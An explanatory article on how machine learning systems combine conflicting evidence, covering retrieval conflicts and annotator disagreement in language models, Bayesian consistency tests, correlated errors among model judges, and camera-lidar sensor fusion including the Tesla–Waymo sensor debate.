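# How machine learning systems handle contradictory evidence from sensors, labels and human feedback

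## What does it mean for a system's sources to contradict each other?

Machine learning systems are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Their sources are the devices, documents and people that supply their evidence. A driverless car takes readings from cameras and radar. A program that looks for tumours learns from scans that radiologists have marked. A chatbot learns from people who compare its answers, and it often fetches web pages before it replies. Sources contradict each other when they support answers that cannot all be right, or make demands that no single output can meet.

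Conflict is easiest to notice at run time, when the inputs disagree, as when a camera shows an empty road but the radar returns an echo. In language models, this kind of conflict arises mainly through retrieval, where software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions entered into Google return conflicting evidence.

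Sources also conflict during training, when annotators give the same example different labels. Such disagreement is common even in medicine. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile cite a disagreement rate above 50% in identifying Parkinson's disease, which group deliberation reduced but could not eliminate. In a radiology study they describe, 13 experts read 427 images, and no expert agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

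The last source of contradiction is human judgment about how a system should behave. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model on their choices. They then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets of this kind and found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other.

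A system that encounters a conflict at run time can still take another reading or decline to answer. But when labels or ratings conflict, a majority vote has usually reduced several opinions to one label before anyone uses the system, so the model receives no sign that there was a dispute.

### Why sources disagree

How to resolve a conflict between two sources depends on its cause. The mildest cause is random error, such as a flicker in a sensor or an annotator clicking the wrong box. These errors fall on both sides of the true value, so averaging reduces them. If nine thermometers have independent random errors of about one degree, their average is off by about a third of a degree.

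Averaging does not reduce systematic bias. If all nine thermometers hang in the sun and read two degrees high, so does their average. The remedy is to measure the bias and subtract it, or to find a thermometer in the shade. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for human labels. It treats an annotator's deviation from the truth as the sum of three parts, due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. Asking the same person again averages out only the part due to the occasion. Asking many people also averages out personal tendencies, provided these do not all lean the same way. Neither removes the part due to the item, because a sentence that is hard to read misleads everybody.

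Sources can also contradict each other when none of them made a mistake. One reason is that a page may be out of date. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, which returned 35, 37 and 38. A system should prefer the newest credible page here rather than average the counts. Another reason is that the sources may describe different things. A search for when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles showed that the dates referred to different company divisions, first cars and so on. In this case the system should keep all the answers and say what each refers to.

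Other contradictions come from differences of value, as when people disagree about whether a joke is offensive. More careful annotators would not remove these disagreements, and a system does better to represent the different views than to choose one and treat the rest as errors. When a source is deliberately lying, however, the system should discard it. The system should also be wary of a source's earlier good behaviour, since a hostile source can behave well to gain trust and exploit it later.

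Cattan and colleagues had experts sort 458 search queries by whether and why the retrieved pages gave different answers. The answers differed for 297 queries. The pages complemented one another in 115 of these cases, reflected opposing opinions or research findings in another 115, differed because some were older than others in 62, and contained misinformation in 5. The researchers picked queries likely to produce conflict, so the proportions do not describe ordinary search traffic, but they are evidence against assuming that every disagreement comes from misinformation. The category for opposing opinions or research findings is too broad for this report, because it includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", and more research could answer only the question about paracetamol.

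*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, telling the answering model the correct cause of a conflict raised the share of answers with the appropriate form from 65.7% to 88.0%. The paper's own rerun, with a more lenient grader, showed a smaller rise, from 87.9% to 95.3%. But models do not identify causes very well. The best one tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the right cause for 70% of queries. When the researchers took a set of pages that agreed and rewrote one to state a plausible falsehood, the same model recognised misinformation in 52% of cases.

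### A Bayesian benchmark

Judging how a system handles conflicting sources requires a standard for correct handling. For factual questions, Bayes' rule provides one. In its simplest form, the rule takes the odds of an answer before any evidence and multiplies them by one factor for each source. Each factor is the chance that the source would give its report if the answer were true, divided by the chance that it would give the same report if the answer were false.

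Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. A source that is right 90% of the time reports A, which multiplies the odds of A by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Another source that is right 70% of the time reports B, which divides the odds of A by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The odds of A are then 9 ÷ 2.33, or 3.86 to 1, a probability of 0.79.

| Reports in favour of B, against one 90% source for A | Odds of A | Probability of A |
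|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| One 70% source | 3.86 to 1 | 0.79 |
| Three independent 70% sources | 0.71 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Three copies of one 70% report | 3.86 to 1 | 0.79 |

If the three sources reporting B are independent, each contributes a factor of 2.33, and the product, about 12.7, outweighs the factor of 9 for A. If they are copies of a single source, they contribute 2.33 only once, and A is the better answer. The reports and the number of names attached to them could be identical in both cases. A majority vote returns B both times and trusting the most reliable source returns A both times, so each rule gives the worse answer in one case.

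Reliability matters just as much. If the source for A were right only 70% of the time, one equally reliable opposing source would leave the odds even. So the benchmark can determine an answer from the reports only if it includes both how often each source is right about this kind of question and how correlated the sources' errors are.

The arithmetic assumes that there are two possible answers and that errors do not favour either. With more answers, how a source goes wrong matters as well as how often. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the ideal update as the sum of the logarithm of the source's odds of being right and a term for how surprising this particular report would be as an error. For example, a pressure gauge may have an excellent overall record but read zero whenever its cable fails. A reading of 4.7 from it deserves trust, but a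 reading of zero is weak evidence that the pressure is zero.

### Correlated errors

Copying is an extreme case of a much more common problem, correlated errors. Two sources have correlated errors when one is more likely to be wrong if the other is wrong. For example, cameras from the same factory can share a flaw that appears in fog, annotators can follow the same misleading instructions, and language models share much of their training text. Agreement between such sources is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

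Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put numbers on the simplest case, two models that check the same false claims. If one wrongly accepts a false claim with probability *p*₁, the other with probability *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Looking for disagreement between two models does not catch the errors they share. If the models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of those claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, both are wrong on 5%, even though their individual error rates are the same. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%.

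For larger groups, a standard formula converts *k* equally correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones, *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, so using better models does not remove the problem.

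Simple rules work badly for reports that are partly correlated, neither fully independent nor plain copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial worlds in which one source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time, and calculated exactly how many independent reports they are equivalent to when they agree. The answer is 3 with no correlation, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 at full correlation. If the 70% reports in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.3, the same calculation, with the 90% source opposing them, gives A a probability of 0.69, between the 0.41 for independent reports and the 0.79 for copies. The popular remedy of counting each source once therefore discards evidence whenever the reports are not pure copies. Shao and colleagues also found that when reports from one source erred independently,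 instructing two strong models to count each source once moved their answers further from the exact probability.

Establishing how much the sources depend on each other is often the harder part. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a text-matching program over 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many originals were missing from the sample. When the team had a language model reword 200 articles, the same program linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Counting how many sources agree fails under these conditions. *LaunderBench* (2026) cites database research from 2009 in which copied values invalidated majority voting.

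### Five tests of consistency

Outside artificial worlds, researchers usually can't calculate the exact probability to compare with a system's answer, but they can change the evidence in a way whose correct effect is known and check whether the answer changes as it should. A system is consistent in this sense if it reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence, however that evidence arrives, and a different conclusion when the evidence or its reliability changes.

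The order test shuffles the sources to see whether the answer changes. Under Bayes' rule it should not, because the rule multiplies factors and their order doesn't affect the product. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) proves this for a system that keeps running estimates of its sources' reliability. In a typical experiment, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler. In four of the models, the same evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first. Some systems change their answers even when given identical input twice, so the shuffled result should be compared with a rerun on unchanged input. In the experiment by Khatri and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 9.4% of its verdicts on the cause of a conflict after shuffling, but 3.4% with nothing changed. The order in which events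 happened is also evidence, so the test must hold it fixed while varying the order of presentation.

The repetition test first adds copies of a report, which should not affect the system's judgment, and then adds an independent report, which should. Many systems fail the first part. Metales and colleagues showed language models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. A system that ignored all additional reports would pass the first part but fail the second. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) therefore vary the number of messages, messengers and original observations separately in *What Counts as Evidence?*.

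The wording test changes only how the content is expressed or laid out. Passing it is little evidence that a system will pass the order test. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports equivalent results for 93.8% and 100% of rewrites that preserved the information, but the order of the evidence still mattered. The two properties also seem to respond differently to training. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), a training term aimed at order mainly improved consistency under reordering.

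A system that always answered A would meet every stability requirement described so far, so the reliability test checks whether its answer changes when it should. The test swaps the track records of two sources that disagree, without changing their reports. In the worked example, giving the 90% record to the source for B and the 70% record to the source for A lowers the probability of A from 0.79 to 0.21. Zhang, Jiang and Lu use records of seven correct reports out of eight and four out of eight, and separately ask the model which source has the better record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records had no effect on its choices. Without the separate question, this result could be mistaken for a failure to recognize which source was better.

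The abstention test checks whether a system declines to answer, or hands the case to a person, when the evidence does not settle the question. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, a system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.75. It should therefore answer A at 0.79 and abstain when three independent sources have raised the probability of B to 0.59. Some language-model methods include an option to abstain. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) gives the model a response rule for each cause of conflict and a fixed reply for insufficient evidence. Models do not always use the option properly. When offered "Unsure", phi4 chose it for 68% of the invented claims after one report and for 4% after three copies, though the copies added no information.

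### Where the benchmark stops

The calculations above assume that a source can be "right 90% of the time", which requires a correct answer. When two people want different things, there may not be one. One request in the datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words of considerations, and the other was 53 words long. A rater who prefers the shorter answer is not mistaken about which is truly better, so a developer could not use past accuracy to decide how much weight that rater deserves. Differences in taste like this, along with unclear requests, influenced more than 75% of the disagreements the researchers analysed.

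Independent reports about a fact push its probability towards 0 or 1, but more data about a preference only measures the disagreement more precisely. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, asking ten thousand more gives a more exact 60%. Bayes' rule can estimate that share, which is itself a fact, but it can't determine what to do about it. Whether the majority gets its way, each user gets a different answer, or a strong objection from a few outweighs a mild preference of many is a choice about how to treat people. For cases where one decision has to stand for everyone, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

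Disagreements between annotators often combine errors with valid differences in judgement. Annotators get tired, misread instructions and overlook mistakes, so *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates invalid labels from differing labels that are each valid. Chew and colleagues propose a way to see which kind is more common. Annotators review one another's labels, and researchers measure where the rejections cluster. If rejections cluster on particular items, whoever labelled them, the annotators are probably looking for the same true label and struggling with the harder items. If they cluster on particular people, or on pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning, it is wrong to assume a single true label.

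## How do systems combine sensors that disagree?

The distance to the car in front has a correct value regardless of anyone's preferences, so the Bayesian benchmark applies to sensor readings more directly than to most other evidence. Engineers worked out formulas for combining such readings long before machine learning, and navigation and tracking systems still use them. Many newer driving systems instead learn from examples how to combine readings. Both approaches depend on how reliable each sensor is, but an engineer can look up the reliability figure only when the system uses the formulas.

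### Inverse-variance weighting

Suppose a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, puts the car ahead at 40 m, while software that estimates distance from camera images puts it at 50 m. The lidar's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 1 m of the true distance, and the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 2 m. Assume that the errors are independent and that neither sensor reads systematically high or low.

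A weighted average gives the lidar some weight *w* and the camera the rest, 1 − *w*. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, the variance of the average (its standard deviation squared) is

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂².

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which happens when *w*σ₁² = (1 − *w*)σ₂². Solving for *w* gives

*w* = σ₂² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Each sensor's weight is then proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance, hence the name inverse-variance weighting. Here the variances are 1 and 4, so the lidar gets a weight of 0.8 and the camera 0.2, and the fused estimate is 42 m. Putting *w* back into the first formula gives a variance of σ₁²σ₂² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²), or 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89 m. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the distance, Bayes' rule gives the same answer.

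The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, repeats this calculation as readings arrive. It first predicts the current distance from the last estimate and the known motion, and raises the variance to allow for anything that may have changed since. It then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction),

where *K* is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's variance and the reading's. With a prediction of 40 m (variance 1) and a reading of 50 m (variance 4), *K* is 0.2 and the new estimate is again 42 m. The prediction simply counts as one more source.

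For a fixed distance, this method passes the order test because each reading adds a term to a sum. It also responds to reliability, since swapping the two standard deviations moves the estimate from 42 m to 48 m. But it fails the repetition test. If a software fault enters the camera reading twice, the estimate moves to 43.3 m and the stated standard deviation falls to 0.82 m, although there is no new information.

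A more serious weakness is that the formula for the fused variance does not contain the readings. If the camera had put the car at 41 m, the fused estimate would have been 40.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.89 m. A camera reading of 500 m would have moved the estimate to 132 m and left the standard deviation unchanged. Adding a sensor always reduces the stated error, however far apart the readings are.

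### Checking whether the readings agree

A separate check can catch such cases. If both sensors measure the same distance and their errors are independent and as large as stated, the gap between the readings averages zero and has a variance of σ₁² + σ₂². Dividing the squared gap by that variance shows whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. In the example, this gives 10² ÷ 5, or 20. With bell-curve errors, the figure exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and exceeds 20 about eight times in a million. Engineers call this check gating, and many systems discard any reading that falls outside the gate. Good readings sometimes fall outside it too. At the 5% threshold, a sensor that reports ten times a second would set off a false alarm about every two seconds, so designers often choose a higher threshold.

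The check cannot show which sensor is wrong, because swapping the two readings leaves the result at 20. The lidar may have picked up a cloud of spray 40 m away, or the camera software may have misestimated the size of the car. Both sensors may also be right, if they measured different objects. The stated errors may also be too small. If both standard deviations were really 4 m, the result would be 3.1 and the gap would be unremarkable.

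When two sensors disagree, a system needs more information to decide which to trust, such as a third sensor with different weaknesses. A Kalman filter with a gate defaults to its own prediction and drops any reading that differs too much from it. This works well when a sensor glitches for a moment, but when the prediction is wrong, for example after the car ahead brakes hard, the filter may keep rejecting the readings that would have corrected it.

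Gating can also make the result depend on the order in which a system processes the readings. Suppose three sensors, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, report 40, 42.5 and 43.5 m, and the system processes them one at a time with the 3.84 threshold.

| Order of the readings | Reading outside the gate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 42.5, 43.5 | None | 42.0 m |
| 40, 43.5, 42.5 | 43.5 | 41.25 m |
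| 43.5, 42.5, 40 | 40 | 43.0 m |

The same three readings lead to estimates up to 1.75 m apart, depending on the order in which the system processes them. Testing all three jointly avoids this because order doesn't affect the result. Here the test would just barely indicate a conflict.

When no further source is available, a system can at least widen its stated error. Physicists often do this when they average conflicting measurements. For two readings, they multiply the standard deviation by the square root of the check's result, which here raises it from 0.89 m to 4 m. The wider error reflects the uncertainty more fairly, but an estimate of 42 m, give or take 4 m, still suggests that 42 m is the most likely distance, when the realistic possibilities may be 40 m and 50 m. A car deciding when to brake may do better using the shorter distance than any average.

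### When nobody knows how correlated the errors are

So far the errors have been independent. In practice two sensors may share a bracket that has shifted or a clock that runs late. If engineers know the correlation *ρ* between the errors, they can allow for it, and the lidar's weight becomes

(σ₂² − *ρ*σ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*ρ*σ₁σ₂).

At a correlation of 0.3 the estimate drops from 42 m to about 41 m. At 0.5 the camera's weight is zero. A system that kept the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at a correlation of 0.5 would report a standard deviation of 0.89 m, but the true value would be 1.06 m, which is worse than the lidar alone.

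Often nobody knows the correlation, for instance when vehicles exchange estimates that already contain some of one another's data. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. It averages the two precisions (one divided by the variance) instead of adding them:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂².

The two terms on the right are also the relative weights of the readings. The system picks the value of ω between 0 and 1 that makes the result most precise. When the readings are positions in two or three dimensions, matrices replace the variances. If neither reading's error is underestimated, the result's error won't be either, whatever the correlation.

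For a single distance, the best ω selects the more precise reading, so the answer in the example is the lidar's 40 m. The method is more useful in several dimensions. Suppose one sensor locates a car to within 1 m across the road and 4 m along it, and another sensor does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 m in both directions. Inverse-variance weighting would give 0.97 m, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

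Covariance intersection can be too cautious. Adding a copy of a reading leaves its stated error unchanged, as it should, but so does adding an independent reading of equal precision. Two independent readings with standard deviations of 1 m justify a fused standard deviation of 0.71 m, but covariance intersection still gives 1 m. It therefore passes the first half of the repetition test and fails the second, while inverse-variance weighting does the reverse. Covariance intersection also does not account for the gap between the readings, so it needs a separate check for conflict.

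### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Sensors also help identify objects, but a sensor may narrow the possibilities without choosing between them. A radar echo might show that an object is a vehicle but not whether it is a car or a van. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents such evidence by dividing a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities. For the radar echo, 0.7 might go to "car or van" and the remaining 0.3, which favors no possibility over another, to the set of all possibilities.

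Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses pair by pair and assigning each product to the overlap of the two sets. Where two sets have no overlap, the rule discards the product. The total of the discarded products, *K*, measures the conflict, and the rule divides everything that remains by 1 − *K* so that the masses again add up to 1. The mass on a set *A* is therefore

*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) ÷ (1 − *K*),

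where the sum runs over all pairs *B* and *C* whose overlap is *A*.

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave an example that made the division notorious. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of its two masses is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The conflict *K* is 0.9999, so dividing by 1 − *K* raises the tumour's mass to exactly 1. Dempster's rule therefore gives complete certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

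Defenders of the rule reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no mass, and the second ruled out meningitis the same way. If both are right, only the tumour is left, and Bayes' rule gives the same result from the same zeros. On this view, the mistake was to treat two fallible doctors as infallible. Shafer's remedy, discounting, moves part of each source's mass to the set of all possibilities, with more moved for less reliable sources. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the combined result is about 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for a tumour, with 5% undecided.

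Other researchers changed Dempster's rule itself. Ronald Yager's version moves the conflicting mass to the set of all possibilities, which leaves the system almost wholly undecided in Zadeh's example. Philippe Smets instead left that mass on the empty set, as a sign that the true answer might be missing from the list. Unlike Dempster's rule, Yager's can give different results depending on the order in which a system combines three or more sources. Discounting looks like the better fix, since the absurd result disappears once the inputs allow for error, but somebody has to estimate each source's reliability. Discounting also does not prevent double counting. If a system enters the same report twice, Dempster's rule raises the mass on "pedestrian" from 0.7 to 0.91.

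### Fusion that a network learns

A neural network that combines sensors usually has no standard deviation or discount rate for an engineer to set. Doruk (2025), in *GAUSSIANOCC3D*, a thesis on camera-lidar fusion, classifies designs by the stage at which they combine the two sensors' data. Early fusion attaches information from the images to the raw lidar points, which makes it sensitive to small errors in alignment or timing. In late fusion, each sensor's network interprets the scene separately, and the system then reconciles the results, which often conflict. Most recent designs fuse at an intermediate stage. Separate networks convert the images and the lidar points into numerical features, which the system places on a common grid, often a view from above. Another network then uses the grid to draw boxes around objects.

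During training, software compares these boxes with boxes that people drew and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. If lidar features predict the correct boxes better in some kind of scene, the adjustments make the output depend more on lidar there. The network therefore learns something about reliability, but this information is spread over so many weights that nobody can read off how much the system relies on the camera for a cyclist 20 m away. What it learns also depends on the conditions in the training data. Doruk criticises common designs for combining the features in a fixed way regardless of their quality, even though heavy rain can fill the lidar data with false returns while the images remain usable, and glare can spoil the images while leaving the lidar data usable.

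### Where cameras and lidar disagree

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) studied these disagreements by running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded drives, rather than by examining the inside of a fusion network. For each human-labelled object, they recorded which of the two detectors found it, counting a detection if its box overlapped the labelled one by enough when viewed from above. Their main results cover 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.

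| Objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Both found it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6% | 22.4% | 37.8% | 31.2% |
| Traffic cones | 16.8% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 38.7% |
| Pedestrians | 13.7% | 20.8% | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| Trucks | 2.9% | 24.2% | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| Within 10 m | 10.4% | 13.5% | 70.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 19.7% |
| Beyond 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 58.3% |

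The lidar detector found 60.2% of all objects and the camera detector 46.4%, so lidar is the better choice for a system that must rely on one sensor everywhere, though not for detecting traffic cones. The share of objects that only the camera detector found was 16.8% for cones and 2.9% for trucks. Small objects reflect few laser pulses, while the large surface of a truck returns some even from far away. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, where designers usually expect lidar to work best, although the rate there (11.3%) was only slightly above the 10.4% at closer range. The lidar detector's lead over the camera detector was 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 behind it, probably because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider lens.

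The table also gives evidence that the two detectors' errors are correlated. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 21% of the objects, but both missed 31%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. Some of this is due to distance, since faraway objects are hard for both to detect. But even within 10 m, both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. So adding a second sensor of a different kind helps, but less than the detectors' separate miss rates would suggest.

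Cao and colleagues next trained a model to predict which detectors would find an object from properties such as its type, size, distance and number of lidar points. Long distance and few lidar points together made objects harder to detect than their separate effects would suggest, so a rule based on distance alone works poorly. For a cone or pedestrian with fewer than five lidar points, the best prediction was that only the camera would find it, but this was right just 54–67% of the time. For a car within 30 m with at least 50 points, the prediction that both detectors would find it was right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend only mildly favoring the camera for cones and pedestrians with few lidar points, rather than always relying on it.

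They used these results to build a reliability map. It gives each patch of ground around the car two scores, which estimate the share of objects there that each detector would find. A fusion network needs the scores before it has detected anything, so the map uses only distance, direction and the local density of lidar points. A small extra layer then multiplies the network's usual weight for each sensor by that sensor's score raised to a power λ, which is learned in training. Suppose the camera's score is 0.4, the lidar's is 0.8, and the features favour neither sensor. The weights are then one third and two thirds if λ is 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 if λ is 2. An engineer can look up any patch of the map and compare it with recorded drives before a car goes on the road.

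The team added the map to four existing fusion detectors and retrained less than 4% of each one's parameters. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

| Fusion detector | Without the map | With the map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
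| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | 0.1 |

BEVFusion gained 1.1 points with the map but only 0.3 when retrained with the extra layer and no map, so most of the gain came from the map. A map of random values lowered the score by 0.2. GAFusion's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its design, which already adapts the most to conditions and so benefits little from the map. GAFusion is also the most accurate of the four, so it may just have less room to improve. But TransFusion and FUTR3D start with almost the same accuracy, and TransFusion, the less adaptive of the two, gains about three times as much, so the researchers' explanation is probably at least partly right.

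The percentages depend on the pair of detectors, but the main pattern does not seem to. The camera alone still found pedestrians more often than it alone found cars when the study used two weaker camera detectors, and in two other datasets. A bigger limitation is that the study counts only objects that were really there. If a lidar reports an obstacle where the road is empty, the study leaves out that disagreement, so the map cannot help a car decide whether to brake for something only one sensor has detected. The map also does not directly account for weather or light.

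### When a sensor degrades or fails

In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) tested fusion in bad weather. Their detector has three separate paths, for the camera, lidar and both together. It picks a path for each possible object based on the data around that object and an estimate of the overall conditions. In clear weather the method scored 71.1, barely ahead of the best competing method at 70.3. In fog it scored 69.2, while the same competing method fell to 61.4 and BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 54.1.

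Part of that advantage may come from training, during which the researchers degraded or removed one sensor's data and taught the selector to prefer the other. Some rival systems were not trained for this kind of problem in the same way. The selector is essential. Without it, the three paths scored 52.4 in clear weather, while a single fused path scored 70.7.

When a sensor failed completely, SARFusion sent most objects down the other sensor's path, but Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figures for that case. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports such figures for the related task of labelling the contents of a whole scene. A fusion method that reduced the influence of unreliable camera data lost 1.2 percentage points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for an existing method. Mohan also found that adding a corrupted sensor could give worse results than using one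 good sensor alone. This may have happened in the weather tests, where FUTR3D, which uses both cameras and lidar, beat the lidar-only detector CenterPoint by 64.2 to 59.3 in clear weather but trailed it by 52.7 to 55.9 in snow. But the two detectors differ in more than their sensors, so the camera data may not be the cause.

### Do extra sensors make a car safer?

Tesla and Waymo, which both make driverless cars, also disagree publicly about whether more sensors can do harm. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its robotaxis use only cameras. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes an August 2025 post in which Musk, Tesla's chief executive, asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and argued that lidar and radar reduce safety through this "sensor contention".

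Inverse-variance weighting combines both sensors' readings instead of choosing one. If the errors are independent and the stated variances are right, the fused estimate is always more precise than the better sensor. Musk's argument is stronger when the variances are wrong, because adding a sensor can make the estimate worse if designers overestimate how good that sensor is. In the example at the start, the camera got a weight of 0.2 because its standard deviation was assumed to be 2 m. If the true standard deviation is above 3 m, the fused estimate is worse than the lidar's reading alone.

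Musk made a similar concession in 2021, in private messages that Electrek later published. He wrote that radar was adding more noise than signal, but accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" and said that no such radar existed. Electrek replied that it did, and that Waymo's cars now carry six high-definition radars. Judging by the messages, he seems to have objected to poor radar, not to combining sensors. Tesla also makes an argument that does not depend on sensors disagreeing. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in February 2026 that cameras already provide enough information and that the remaining problem is AI, according to a post quoted by Finviz.

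Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against camera-only driving in August 2026 without naming Tesla. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that he accepted that cameras could roughly match human drivers, but said that for performance far above the human level, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost blank while the lidar data clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) reports that he also conceded that more sensors mean more complexity.

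Bayes' rule gives a direct answer to Musk's question about the dust storm. Suppose a camera system misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 95% in thick dust, and correctly reports nothing 99% of the time when nobody is there. In clear air, a report of no pedestrian multiplies the odds that one is there by 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence that the road is empty. In dust, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, so the camera's report is very weak evidence against the lidar's. The system can easily resolve the disagreement if it can tell that it is in a dust storm.

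The companies' safety records are limited evidence about sensors. According to Electrek, Waymo's cars had driven 220 million miles without a human driver and had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance. Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board, and had covered 380,000 miles with nobody supervising. Waymo's record is good evidence that disagreements between sensors need not make a car dangerous, but it does not show that cameras alone could never do as well. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits detailed maps and an independent system that checks every planned path, as well as the sensors. Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles are too few to measure the rate of serious-injury crashes, since people on average drive much further than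 that between them.

A fairer test would remove sensors and keep everything else the same. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says the company did something like this while training its models and that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor. But the article gives no figures, and better visibility may not mean fewer crashes. A system built for three kinds of sensor may also use its cameras less well than one built for cameras alone.

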